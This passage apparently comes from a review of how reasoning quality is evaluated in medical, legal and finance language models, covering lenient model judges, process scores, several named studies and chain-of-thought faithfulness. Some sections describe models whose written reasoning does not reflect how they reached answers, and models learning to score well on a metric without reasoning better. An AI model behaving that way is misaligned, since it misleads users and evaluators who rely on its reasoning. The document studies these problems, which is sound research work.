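The judge may know the right answer, as in the study by Pathak and colleagues, who gave it to their judge with every trace. This risks what *BiasScope* (2026), a study of model judges, calls fallacy-oversight bias, where a judge looks only at the conclusion and so scores bad reasoning too high when the answer is right and good reasoning too low when the answer is wrong.

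Some evidence suggests that giving a judge the correct answer affects its ability to find errors less than one might expect. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to find errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Across three types of error, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the twelfth showed a tiny improvement. This is reassuring, but a judge that can solve the problem already has the answer, so providing it changes little. The researchers also measured how well the models found errors overall, not whether they were more lenient towards flawed reasoning that reached the correct answer.

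The answer may also count directly towards the reasoning score, as the court's order does in the LEGIT score. Researchers can easily correct this by publishing the parts of the score separately.

The third way is harder to notice. Many evaluators score steps for their utility, which Lee and Hockenmaier define as whether a step contributes to the correct final answer. It is one of the four marks in Pathak and colleagues' score. One way to measure it is conditional V-information:

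CVI(t → a | q) = −log g′(a | q) + log g(a | q, t)

Here q is the question, a is the right answer and t is the step or trace. One model, g′, estimates the probability of the right answer from the question alone, and a second model, g, estimates it from the question and t. The result is positive if t makes the right answer easier to predict and negative if it makes it harder.

Suppose g′, given the facts of the insurance case, assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer, which is that the insurer does not pay. Trace B's sentence "Claims of this kind usually fail" might raise that probability to 0.8, so its utility is log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit. Trace A's first finding, that the death was sudden, favours the family and might lower the probability to 0.3, so its utility is log₂(0.3/0.4), or about −0.4 bits. The court agreed that the death was sudden, and a lawyer would expect any full analysis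 to include the point, yet it scores lower than a generalisation that nothing in the file supports.

The same problem affects step scorers that developers train on outcomes. To label a step, the developer has a model finish the solution many times from that point. The label is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer, so six successes in eight attempts give 0.75. This saves work because nobody has to read the step. But a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step in a hard problem gets a low one if the model usually goes wrong later.

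Lee and Hockenmaier compared how well scorers found errors in maths solutions with how well they picked out solutions with right answers. The two abilities were related (R² = 0.69, where 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly), but less closely than the abilities to judge validity and coherence. Among scorers built on the same model, those trained on outcomes were much worse at finding errors than those trained on labelled steps. Choosing training examples that did well on both counts produced a strong scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found labelled steps particularly important for finding errors on ProcessBench, where a scorer trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

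Finally, knowing the subject improves both the answer and the reasoning. A model that learns a missing anatomical fact will give both a better trace and the right answer. Groundedness requires true facts, so no process score that measures it can be entirely independent of knowledge. Evaluators can remove the first three influences, but they should expect some correlation between process scores and accuracy to remain.

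### Two models with the same accuracy

A lenient judge can hide a large difference in reasoning quality. In a constructed example, models P and Q each answer 200 questions and get 150 right. P's reasoning traces are sound for 135 of its right answers (90%), and Q's for 90 (60%). A lawyer or doctor who reads the traces would much prefer P.

The judge passes every sound trace, but it also passes 80% of the unsound traces that end in the right answer.

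| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 150 | 150 |
| Sound traces among them | 135 (90%) | 90 (60%) |
| Unsound traces the judge passes | 12 of 15 | 48 of 60 |
| Traces the judge reports as sound | 147 (98%) | 138 (92%) |

The 30-point gap has shrunk to 6 points. In general, if s is the true share of sound traces and m is the share of unsound traces that the judge marks as sound, the judge's score is s + m(1 − s). Any gap between two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − m, which is one fifth here. If the evaluators then average this score with answer accuracy, which is 75% for both models, P gets 86.5% and Q gets 83.5%, which most readers would consider a tie.

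The smaller gap is also easier to miss by chance. With 150 traces per model, a true gap of 30 points is more than six times its standard error, while the reported gap of 6 points is only about 2.4 times its standard error.

Evaluators can partly correct for the judge's errors by having experts check a sample of traces and estimate m, the share of unsound traces the judge passes. If m is 80%, they can work backwards from the reported 98% and 92% to the true figures of 90% and 60%. But a small error in m can cause a larger error in the result. If Q writes more smoothly than P and the judge passes 85% of its unsound traces, the judge reports 94% for Q. Evaluators who still assume 80% would then estimate that 70% of Q's traces are sound, which is ten points too high.

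### Domaino1s: finance and law

Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025) encountered these problems in *Domaino1s* with two models they built, one for finance and one for law. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 2,000 examples per field, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. If the trained model's confidence in the words of a step is too low, it generates the step again and keeps the version with higher confidence.

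The finance model uses five days of tweets to predict whether a share price will rise or fall on the next trading day. It answered 52.0% of 7,866 questions correctly, the highest share of the 12 models compared, but guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy on such a task is almost no evidence about reasoning, so Chu and colleagues tried changing the input.

The experiment used 440 cases from 55 companies, with tweets sorted into positive and negative. For each case, five sets of ten tweets were built, each with between one and nine positive tweets. The table shows how often Domaino1s and an existing model, Finance-Llama-3, predicted a rise.

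| Positive tweets | Finance-Llama-3 | Domaino1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| 3 in 10 | 18.2% | 39.1% |
| 5 in 10 | 54.5% | 52.7% |
| 7 in 10 | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 100% | 88.2% |

Finance-Llama-3 and Domaino1s were both right between 48% and 52% of the time in every row of the table. Finance-Llama-3 nearly always followed the majority of the tweets, while Domaino1s went against it more often. Chu and colleagues conclude that Domaino1s weighs all the tweets and that the accuracy scores did not show this.

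The second half of that conclusion is right, since two models had the same accuracy but behaved very differently. The first half does not follow. A program that only counted the positive tweets, and predicted a rise with a probability equal to their share, would produce 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which is close to Domaino1s's column. Following nine negative tweets out of ten is also sensible, unless the tenth contains important news. A test of whether a model weighs the tweets would have to vary their importance as well as the number that are positive.

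A right answer can be weak evidence of sound reasoning, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The tweets report that Apple's shares have fallen sharply, that the company is cutting production plans and that an analyst has downgraded it. Domaino1s lists mostly bad news, mentions "grade-point negativity" and concludes that the outlook is positive. The price did rise, and Chu and colleagues present this as a success for step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning looks unsound.

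The legal test of Domaino1s is more convincing. It used 500 questions with the information needed to answer them removed. One question was whether Microsoft sometimes enables schools to monitor what students do on its services, but the terms of service were left out. Law-Chat, an existing legal model, confidently answered no, which was wrong. Domaino1s answered that this could not be determined without Microsoft's documents.

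Law-Chat's accuracy on these questions was 26.2% and Domaino1s's was 3.6%, but refusing to answer was the better response, because a lawyer who guesses at the contents of a missing contract is dangerous. A model that refused every question would look even better on this test, so the result has to be read alongside accuracy on complete questions, where Domaino1s averaged 78.3% and Law-Chat 57.7%. Domaino1s evidently does answer when it has the facts. The test is also imperfect because someone who happens to know Microsoft's policy could answer the example correctly without the document.

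Chu and colleagues also introduced a process score, PROOF-Score. GPT-4o reads the question and the response and gives marks from 1 to 7 for the completeness of the reasoning (RC), safety in the field (DS) and factual accuracy (FA). The score is their average:

PROOF-Score = (RC + DS + FA) / 3

The judge does not receive the correct answer, which removes one way accuracy could influence its marks. Accuracy can still influence them because the instructions for factual accuracy list false conclusions among the reasons for the lowest mark. A model can also raise its safety mark by adding a disclaimer, since a completely safe answer gets 5 without explicit warnings and can get 7 with suitable ones.

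Domaino1s had the highest scores in both fields, 6.36 for finance and 6.68 for law. Chu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave high marks to wrong answers with clear reasoning. If the finance scores cover the same questions as the accuracy figure, it must have done so often there, because the wrong answers would have averaged about 5.7 even if every right answer had received a perfect 7. Such marks are defensible for share prices, which can fall after an excellent analysis. They would be alarming for a legal question with one right answer, and Chu and colleagues say that accuracy should come first for such tasks.

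On the legal questions, models sometimes gave almost no reasoning to score. According to the paper's figures on length, the original Qwen2.5's responses averaged 1.3 words, yet the model scored 3.43. The score for a bare "yes" can reflect only the answer and its safety. Much of Domaino1s's lead over such models comes from giving any explanation at all.

To check GPT-4o's marks, three people with doctorates in finance and three with doctorates in law scored the responses to 30% of the questions by the same rules.

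| Model | Answer accuracy | GPT-4o's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domaino1s, finance | 52.0% | 6.36 | 5.83 |
| Qwen2.5, finance | 51.2% | 6.28 | 5.14 |
| Finance-LLM | 48.1% | 6.02 | 4.71 |
| Domaino1s, law | 78.3% | 6.68 | 6.30 |
| Law-Chat | 57.7% | 3.34 | 3.27 |
| Open-Australian-Legal | 4.7% | 5.15 | 2.38 |

The experts also ranked Domaino1s first in both fields. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.94 for the finance models and 0.77 for the legal ones. GPT-4o scored every model higher than the experts did, except for three that the team automatically gave zero because they offered no explanation.

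GPT-4o made its worst mistake with Open-Australian-Legal, a small model that wrote long responses and got almost every question wrong. GPT-4o ranked it fourth of the ten legal models, while the experts ranked it eighth. The process score depended less on accuracy in this case, but that was not an improvement, because GPT-4o gave good marks to text that the experts found poor.

A judge can also score reasoning wrongly because its own answer to the question is wrong. Chu and colleagues tried a second scoring model, TIGERScore, on a question about whether Amazon may let others use content that a customer uploads. The contract allows this, but TIGERScore judged that it does not, and penalised Qwen2.5 for a correct answer with a correct one-sentence reason. TIGERScore found no errors when Domaino1s reached the same conclusion at greater length.

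### Designs that help

The simplest change is to hide the correct answer from the raters, along with the model's own final answer where possible. This slows the marking and requires raters who know the subject well. Zheng and colleagues gave ProcessBench's annotators the reference solutions because even people with doctoral-level training became hesitant without them. Hiding the answer can also make raters miss real faults. A lawyer who knows that the insurer won will look for the flaw in Trace A and find the missing illness, while one who doesn't know might accept the argument. One compromise is to have raters mark each trace before and after seeing the answer, and to report both marks. This takes more time, but it shows how much the answer influenced them.

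Evaluators can also compare models on their right answers only, as the MedGuideX study does in medicine. Differences in accuracy then cannot directly affect the score. But this method discards the wrong answers, which readers most need to catch. It can also be unfair to the better model if that model solves more hard problems, because ProcessBench found more unsound traces among right answers to those problems. Evaluators can avoid this unfairness by using only questions that both models got right. For P and Q, that leaves between 100 and 150 of the original 200 questions, and a lenient judge will still shrink the gap between the two models.

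Removing necessary facts from a question tests whether a model's answer depends on them, which a right answer alone cannot show. In the insurance case, an evaluator could delete the policy's terms and ask again whether the insurer pays. A model that reasons from the terms should respond with a request for them, while the model behind Trace B would probably still reject the claim. An expert has to confirm that each question can't be answered without the missing facts, which is a lot of work for 500 questions. Evaluators also need to ask the complete versions, or a model that declines to answer too often will look careful.

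The most informative option is to report the numbers for all four combinations of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound trace. A hospital could then see how often a right answer came with reasoning a doctor should not rely on. Wrong answers with sound traces would point to errors in the answer key, or to models whose final answers differ from the conclusions of their traces. However, experts would also have to read the traces behind wrong answers, and decide whether each trace is sound when many are only partly so. Some of the numbers will also be small. P has only 15 right answers with unsound traces, so if the experts changed their minds about five of them, the count would fall by a third.

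## Whether specialised training makes reasoning more transparent

A hospital might expect a medical model to give clearer and sounder reasons than a general one. Whether it does depends partly on how the developers specialised it.

### Kinds of specialisation

Developers can continue a model's training on a field's texts, such as textbooks or court judgments. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of questions with either bare answers or worked reasoning. They can use reinforcement learning to reward right answers or high marks under a rubric. Or they can leave the model unchanged and supply relevant sources with each question, often with a prompt that sets out the field's usual procedure.

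The table shows what one might expect each method to do to a trace.

| Method | Logic | Coverage | Legibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the field's texts | Truer facts | More points to draw on | More technical language | Little change |
| Training on bare answers | Little change | Worse if the model writes less | Shorter traces, or none | Weaker, because the model learns to answer directly |
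| Training on worked reasoning | Better if the examples are sound | Better, because the examples show what experts consider | More orderly | Uncertain, because a model can write an expert's steps without using them |
| Rewards for right answers | Better where the steps help | Points that don't affect the answer may disappear | May get worse | Uncertain |
| Rewards from a rubric | Better on whatever the rubric checks | Better on the listed points, with a risk of padding | Better if the rubric includes it | Uncertain |
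| Sources and procedures in the prompt | Better grounded | Better if the search finds the right sources | Easier to check | Uncertain, because a model can cite a source it did not use |

Any of the training methods can also do harm. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows. In the LEGIT experiments on Korean cases, retrieval improved every part of the score, while reinforcement learning led to more correct conclusions but coverage of fewer issues.

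### Turning guidelines into training material

Clinical guidelines are full of rules about what to do for which patient. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, turned such rules into small computer programs and used them to train a medical model:

1. They started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from American sources.
2. A language model extracted recommendations definite enough to state as a rule, which left 3,796 after checks.
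3. They converted each recommendation into a decision tree, with conditions such as whether the patient is 65 or older. A language model checked the trees and passed 2,800.
4. They compiled the trees into Python functions, of which 2,793 worked.
5. They filled in details of imaginary patients and ran the functions to get the right answers. A language model then wrote out the reasoning that led to each answer.

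This produced 4,963 ordinary questions and 5,028 counterfactual ones, which ask how the answer would change if one fact were different. For example, an invented rule might be that a doctor should refer patients who are 65 or older and have poor kidney function. The model is told that the doctor referred a 70-year-old, but not how well the patient's kidneys worked, and is asked what should happen if the patient were 50. It has to infer from the referral that the kidney function was poor, keep that fact fixed while changing the age, and conclude that the rule no longer calls for a referral.

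Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on both kinds of question, then applied reinforcement learning on the ordinary ones, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format. They also tried a reward that checked the inferred fact in counterfactual questions, but it worked less well. The final model's rewards therefore never depended on whether its reasoning followed the guideline.

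The larger model, which has 9 billion parameters, improved its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on the raw text of the guidelines lowered its accuracy on one of these benchmarks, a set of exam questions called MedQA, from 73.2% to 65.0%, so training on this text evidently did not teach the model to apply the guidelines.

### Two physicians compare MedGuideX with GPT-5.0

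On the case reports collected by Wu and colleagues, MedGuideX-9B gave 62.8% of the doctors' reasons and GPT-5.0 gave 50.8%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the guideline training, but they report no such figure for the untuned Qwen3.5-9B, so the training may have added a lot or nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge, also wrote training traces for MedGuideX and might recognise points more easily in prose like its own.

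The two models' explanations are also different kinds of text. OpenAI hides GPT-5.0's raw trace, so the comparison uses the explanation in its answer. In one published example, that explanation has fewer than 60 words, while MedGuideX's has about 230 and therefore much more room for matching points. MedGuideX correctly diagnosed a woman's eye disease and GPT-5.0 did not. But MedGuideX misplaced some cells, describing them as in the chamber in front of the lens, where the case report had ruled out inflammation, instead of in the gel behind it. Its trace also uses "However" where there is no contrast, because the arguments before and after the word support the same correct diagnosis.

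The physician study avoids the problem of using a model as the judge. Two practising physicians compared the models' explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They did not know which model had written which explanation, and the order was random. Each physician judged 20 cases, ten of them shared, giving 40 judgments on each quality.

| Quality | MedGuideX preferred | GPT-5.0 preferred | Same |
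|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (the paper's "evidence faithfulness") | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Validity | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The paper's headline percentages leave out ties, so the result for groundedness is 85% even though the physicians saw no difference half the time. The advantage in completeness is too large to be luck, but longer explanations may account for part of it. The clarity question asked which response was more concise and focused, so the near tie suggests that the physicians did not find MedGuideX's text badly padded. Still, two physicians' preferences on 30 cases are a small basis for a general claim, and the paper does not report how well they agreed on the shared cases.

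The physicians could see the correct diagnosis, so using only cases that both models got right stopped the physicians from simply preferring the right answer. But it also excluded every case that either model got wrong. GPT-5.0 diagnosed 55.0% of the full set correctly and MedGuideX 41.4%, so GPT-5.0 was right and MedGuideX was wrong in at least 13% of cases, all of which were excluded.

The restriction may not have worked perfectly either. The paper's sample questionnaire page, labelled case 10, shows a response with the diagnosis of acute pancreatitis when the correct answer is a condition that mimics it. The page may be only an illustration, but if it comes from the study, the physicians had a good reason to prefer the other response.

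### Legal models and insider trading

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on Chinese insider-trading decisions, using MSLR, a dataset of 1,389 documents. Legal experts designed a template that follows a lawyer's usual order of issue, rule, application and conclusion, with about 43 entries per case. Recall is the share of those entries that a model's analysis matches. DeepSeek-R1 separately scored each analysis for coherence as 1, 0.5 or 0.

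The models were given two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning, and the second added the experts' own sequence of six stages, from the creation of the inside information to the penalty. The table gives results for some of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Recall, standard | Recall, experts' stages | Coherence, standard | Coherence, experts' stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
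| Law Justice (legal, 8B) | 39.8 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 42.7 |
| CleverLaw (legal, 8B) | 41.9 | 43.5 | 40.2 | 43.6 |
| Lawyer-LLM (legal) | 45.9 | 52.6 | 27.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Chinese (general) | 46.8 | 53.9 | 29.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 56.8 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 72.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |

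Under the standard prompt, average recall was 42% for the four legal models, 58% for the eight general models and 59% for the seven reasoning models. Average coherence, in the same order, was 29%, 60% and 73%. The legal models scored lowest on both measures, but the general group includes models many times larger. The test also leaves out the models that the legal ones were built on, so its results cannot show what the legal training changed. The closest comparison is between Law Justice and Llama3-8B-Chinese, both built on Llama models of the same size. The legal model had lower recall and slightly higher coherence.

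All four legal models did better with the experts' stages, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did much worse. Legal experts who read the outputs found that the imposed order had led reasoning models to misapply the law and invent content. When Yu and colleagues instead asked models to plan their own approach first, the models generally did better than with the experts' stages. A law firm should therefore test its preferred procedure on the model it uses before adding it to every prompt.

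The coherence scores call for some caution. DeepSeek-R1, which served as the judge, gave its own analyses the highest score. Its grades matched the experts' on 88% of 380 outputs, but that figure is not corrected for chance. Lawyer-LLM's coherence more than doubled with the experts' stages while its recall rose by less than 7 points, so the judge may have given higher scores for tidy structure. Recall is also an imperfect measure, because a model can match many of the entries, such as dates and amounts, by copying them from the file.

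### Sources and procedures without further training

Giving a model the field's knowledge along with the question can help a lot, even without specialised training. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the general model Qwen3-8B unchanged. Legal experts spent seven months mapping how the articles of China's Civil Code depend on each other, and a search program used the map to choose articles for each question. The model was prompted to state the rules, then the facts, then the conclusion.

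Accuracy on 723 bar-exam questions rose from 25.5% to 40.5%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3. The expert procedure mattered more than the search. Given the articles cited in the official explanations, the model scored only 31.1% without written reasoning and 41.2% with the procedure. Some of that gain is probably specific to exams, because the instructions include advice on questions that ask for the *incorrect* statement.

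Reasoning scores improved much less. On civil cases from Shi and colleagues' legal benchmark, the full system scored 47.4 for reasoning, compared with 46.5 for the same model with an ordinary search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish faithfulness, but the output makes it easier to check which article supports which conclusion.

In medicine, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in judged reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the quality of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on five benchmarks. The average score was 44.7 with an ordinary search and 69.2 with MedRAG, which uses a medical search model. Training both the model and its search with reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions brought the score to 72.3. Access to better medical sources seems to have helped more than changing the model, though the systems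 may differ in more than their search.

*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) found that two relevant worked examples in the prompt helped small models more than fine-tuning on 34,293 such examples. Combining the two methods helped most.

### Does fine-tuning weaken the link between trace and answer?

In an early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, everyday-knowledge and maths questions. Only the maths training examples included reasoning. To test the models, they adapted a method from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which damages a model's reasoning trace to see whether its answer changes. On average, the models relied less on their traces after fine-tuning.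 The effect was clear in Llama and minimal in GPT-4.

One would expect this from training on answers alone, because a model that has learned to go straight from symptoms to diagnosis needs its written steps less.

Fine-tuning can also remove the reasoning trace altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers had no separate trace. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing complete traces on chemistry questions. Their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so the training would have looked successful to anyone measuring only accuracy.

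The behaviour carried over to other subjects. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace only 60% of the time and answered correctly 80% of the time. When it wrote a complete trace, its answers were right 98% of the time.

Even when a fine-tuned model produced no reasoning trace, a user might still have seen reasons in the answer itself, because the training answers contained explanations. Twist and colleagues preserved many more traces by adding an empty reasoning section to the training examples and excluding it from what the model learned to imitate. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for some models, but Olmo-3-7B produced complete traces on only 24% of chemistry questions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records should count the traces before and after training.

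*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gives a less direct warning about medical fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on medical reasoning raised the share of steps consistent with medical textbooks from 49.7% to 63.4%, and reinforcement learning on the same base model raised it to 60.2%. But fine-tuning lowered a measure called information gain from 0.39 to 0.22, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 0.42. The paper concludes that fine-tuning often improves accuracy but reduces reasoning quality.

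That conclusion depends on an odd measure. After each step, another model calculates a perplexity, which falls as the correct answer becomes easier to predict. Information gain is the average fall per step. When one adds up the changes between neighbouring steps, everything except the first and last values cancels out:

information gain = (perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) / number of steps

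Spreading the same argument over twice as many steps would therefore halve a model's score. The finding shows that the fine-tuned model reasoned less efficiently, as the paper also says, but not that its reasoning was less sound.

Reinforcement learning may be a greater risk to faithfulness than fine-tuning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models by planting a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of each model's own reasoning. A model passed if the argument changed its position and it never switched sides without explaining why. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they switched sides without explanation. Within model families, fine-tuning tended to preserve faithfulness, while adding reinforcement learning for correct answers could reduce it even when accuracy did not fall. Failures were less common in law than in maths and code.

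The test is rather harsh. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model fails if its position has not changed, even when it spots the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer, which a lawyer would call good reasoning. The models were general ones, so the result concerns a training method that developers of specialised models use, not those models themselves.

Some other training has improved faithfulness. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on problems about cause and effect raised its faithfulness scores in three other domains. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to reason more briefly does not always make their reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports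 mixed results from an earlier attempt to train for faithfulness directly, which lowered accuracy by about 20% on one dataset.

So fine-tuning does not inherently weaken the link, and what the training examples contain seems to matter more than their subject. Xu and colleagues' audit found similar results for medical and general models. They also retested four medical models on other subjects, where the results differed mainly between models that wrote out their reasoning and models that compressed it.

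### Old specialists and new generalists

General models have improved so quickly that a specialised model can fall behind a newer general one of the same size. In Shen and colleagues' tests, MedAlpaca 7B, from 2023, averaged 25.8% accuracy. BioMistral 7B and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, both from 2024, averaged 30.9% and 45.1%, and Hulu-Med 7B, from 2025, averaged 51.3%. Qwen3.5, a newer general model, also averaged 51.3% with only 4 billion parameters. MedGuideX's lead over the older medical models therefore owes a lot to its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was already ahead of them before it was trained on guidelines.

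The pattern in law is similar. On the bar-exam questions, DISC-LawLLM, an older legal model, scored 18.1%, while the general model Qwen3-8B scored 25.5%. The exception was LegalOne, an 8-billion-parameter legal model from 2026, which scored 30.3%.

These figures measure accuracy, which does not necessarily match reasoning quality. MedGemma 27B, for example, had the best reasoning score on MedThink-Bench despite poor accuracy. But comparisons can easily go wrong when one model is newer than the other. A study reveals little about the effect of specialised training if it compares a 2024 legal model with a 2026 general model, or GPT-5.0, from 2025, with a later medical model.

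Studies disagree on how model size affects faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks tested, while *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their reasoning steps more, whatever their later training. Whichever is right for current models, comparing the faithfulness of a small specialist with that of a large generalist also mixes the effect of size with that of specialisation.

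### Better reasoning or better imitation

The claim that specialised models reason more transparently is too broad. The best evidence for it is that two physicians found MedGuideX's explanations more complete and better grounded than GPT-5.0's. But the two models also differ in size, base model and how much of their reasoning a reader can see, so the physicians' preference cannot be attributed to MedGuideX's medical training. The MSLR results are evidence against the claim, but they have the same kinds of confound.

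Specialised models also do more than imitate the field's style. Style alone would not explain why MedGuideX is more accurate than the model it was built from, or why more of a model's steps agree with textbooks after specialised training. Both comparisons are fairer because each is between a specialised model and the model it started from. However, Shen and colleagues chose the final version of MedGuideX partly by its validation results on two of the four benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated its scores.

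Imitation is a more serious worry when training and testing use the same kind of material. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that Domaino1s learned from and later graded the model, although human experts also ranked Domaino1s first. In the LEGIT experiments, the model's reward during training was the test score. In such cases, a model can learn what scores well without reasoning any better, and only a different test would reveal this.

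A model trained on thousands of insurance judgments might learn that good analyses mention the deceased's medical history, and so add the fainting to Trace A. Coverage would rise, and a lawyer would prefer the new trace. But the model might have learned only to mention the fainting, while still favouring payment whenever someone dies with food in his airway.

Removing the fainting from the file would show whether the answer depended on it. For medical cases, Shen and colleagues' guideline programs can supply better edits than the audit's, which rarely changed the correct answer. They generated 7,993 pairs of patients who differed in one fact, and the guideline's answer changed in 7,205 of them. The team used such pairs for training. With new guidelines and a physician to check the cases, the same method could test whether MedGuideX changes its answer when the decisive fact changes, whether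 its trace gives that fact as the reason, and whether the untuned Qwen3.5 does any worse.
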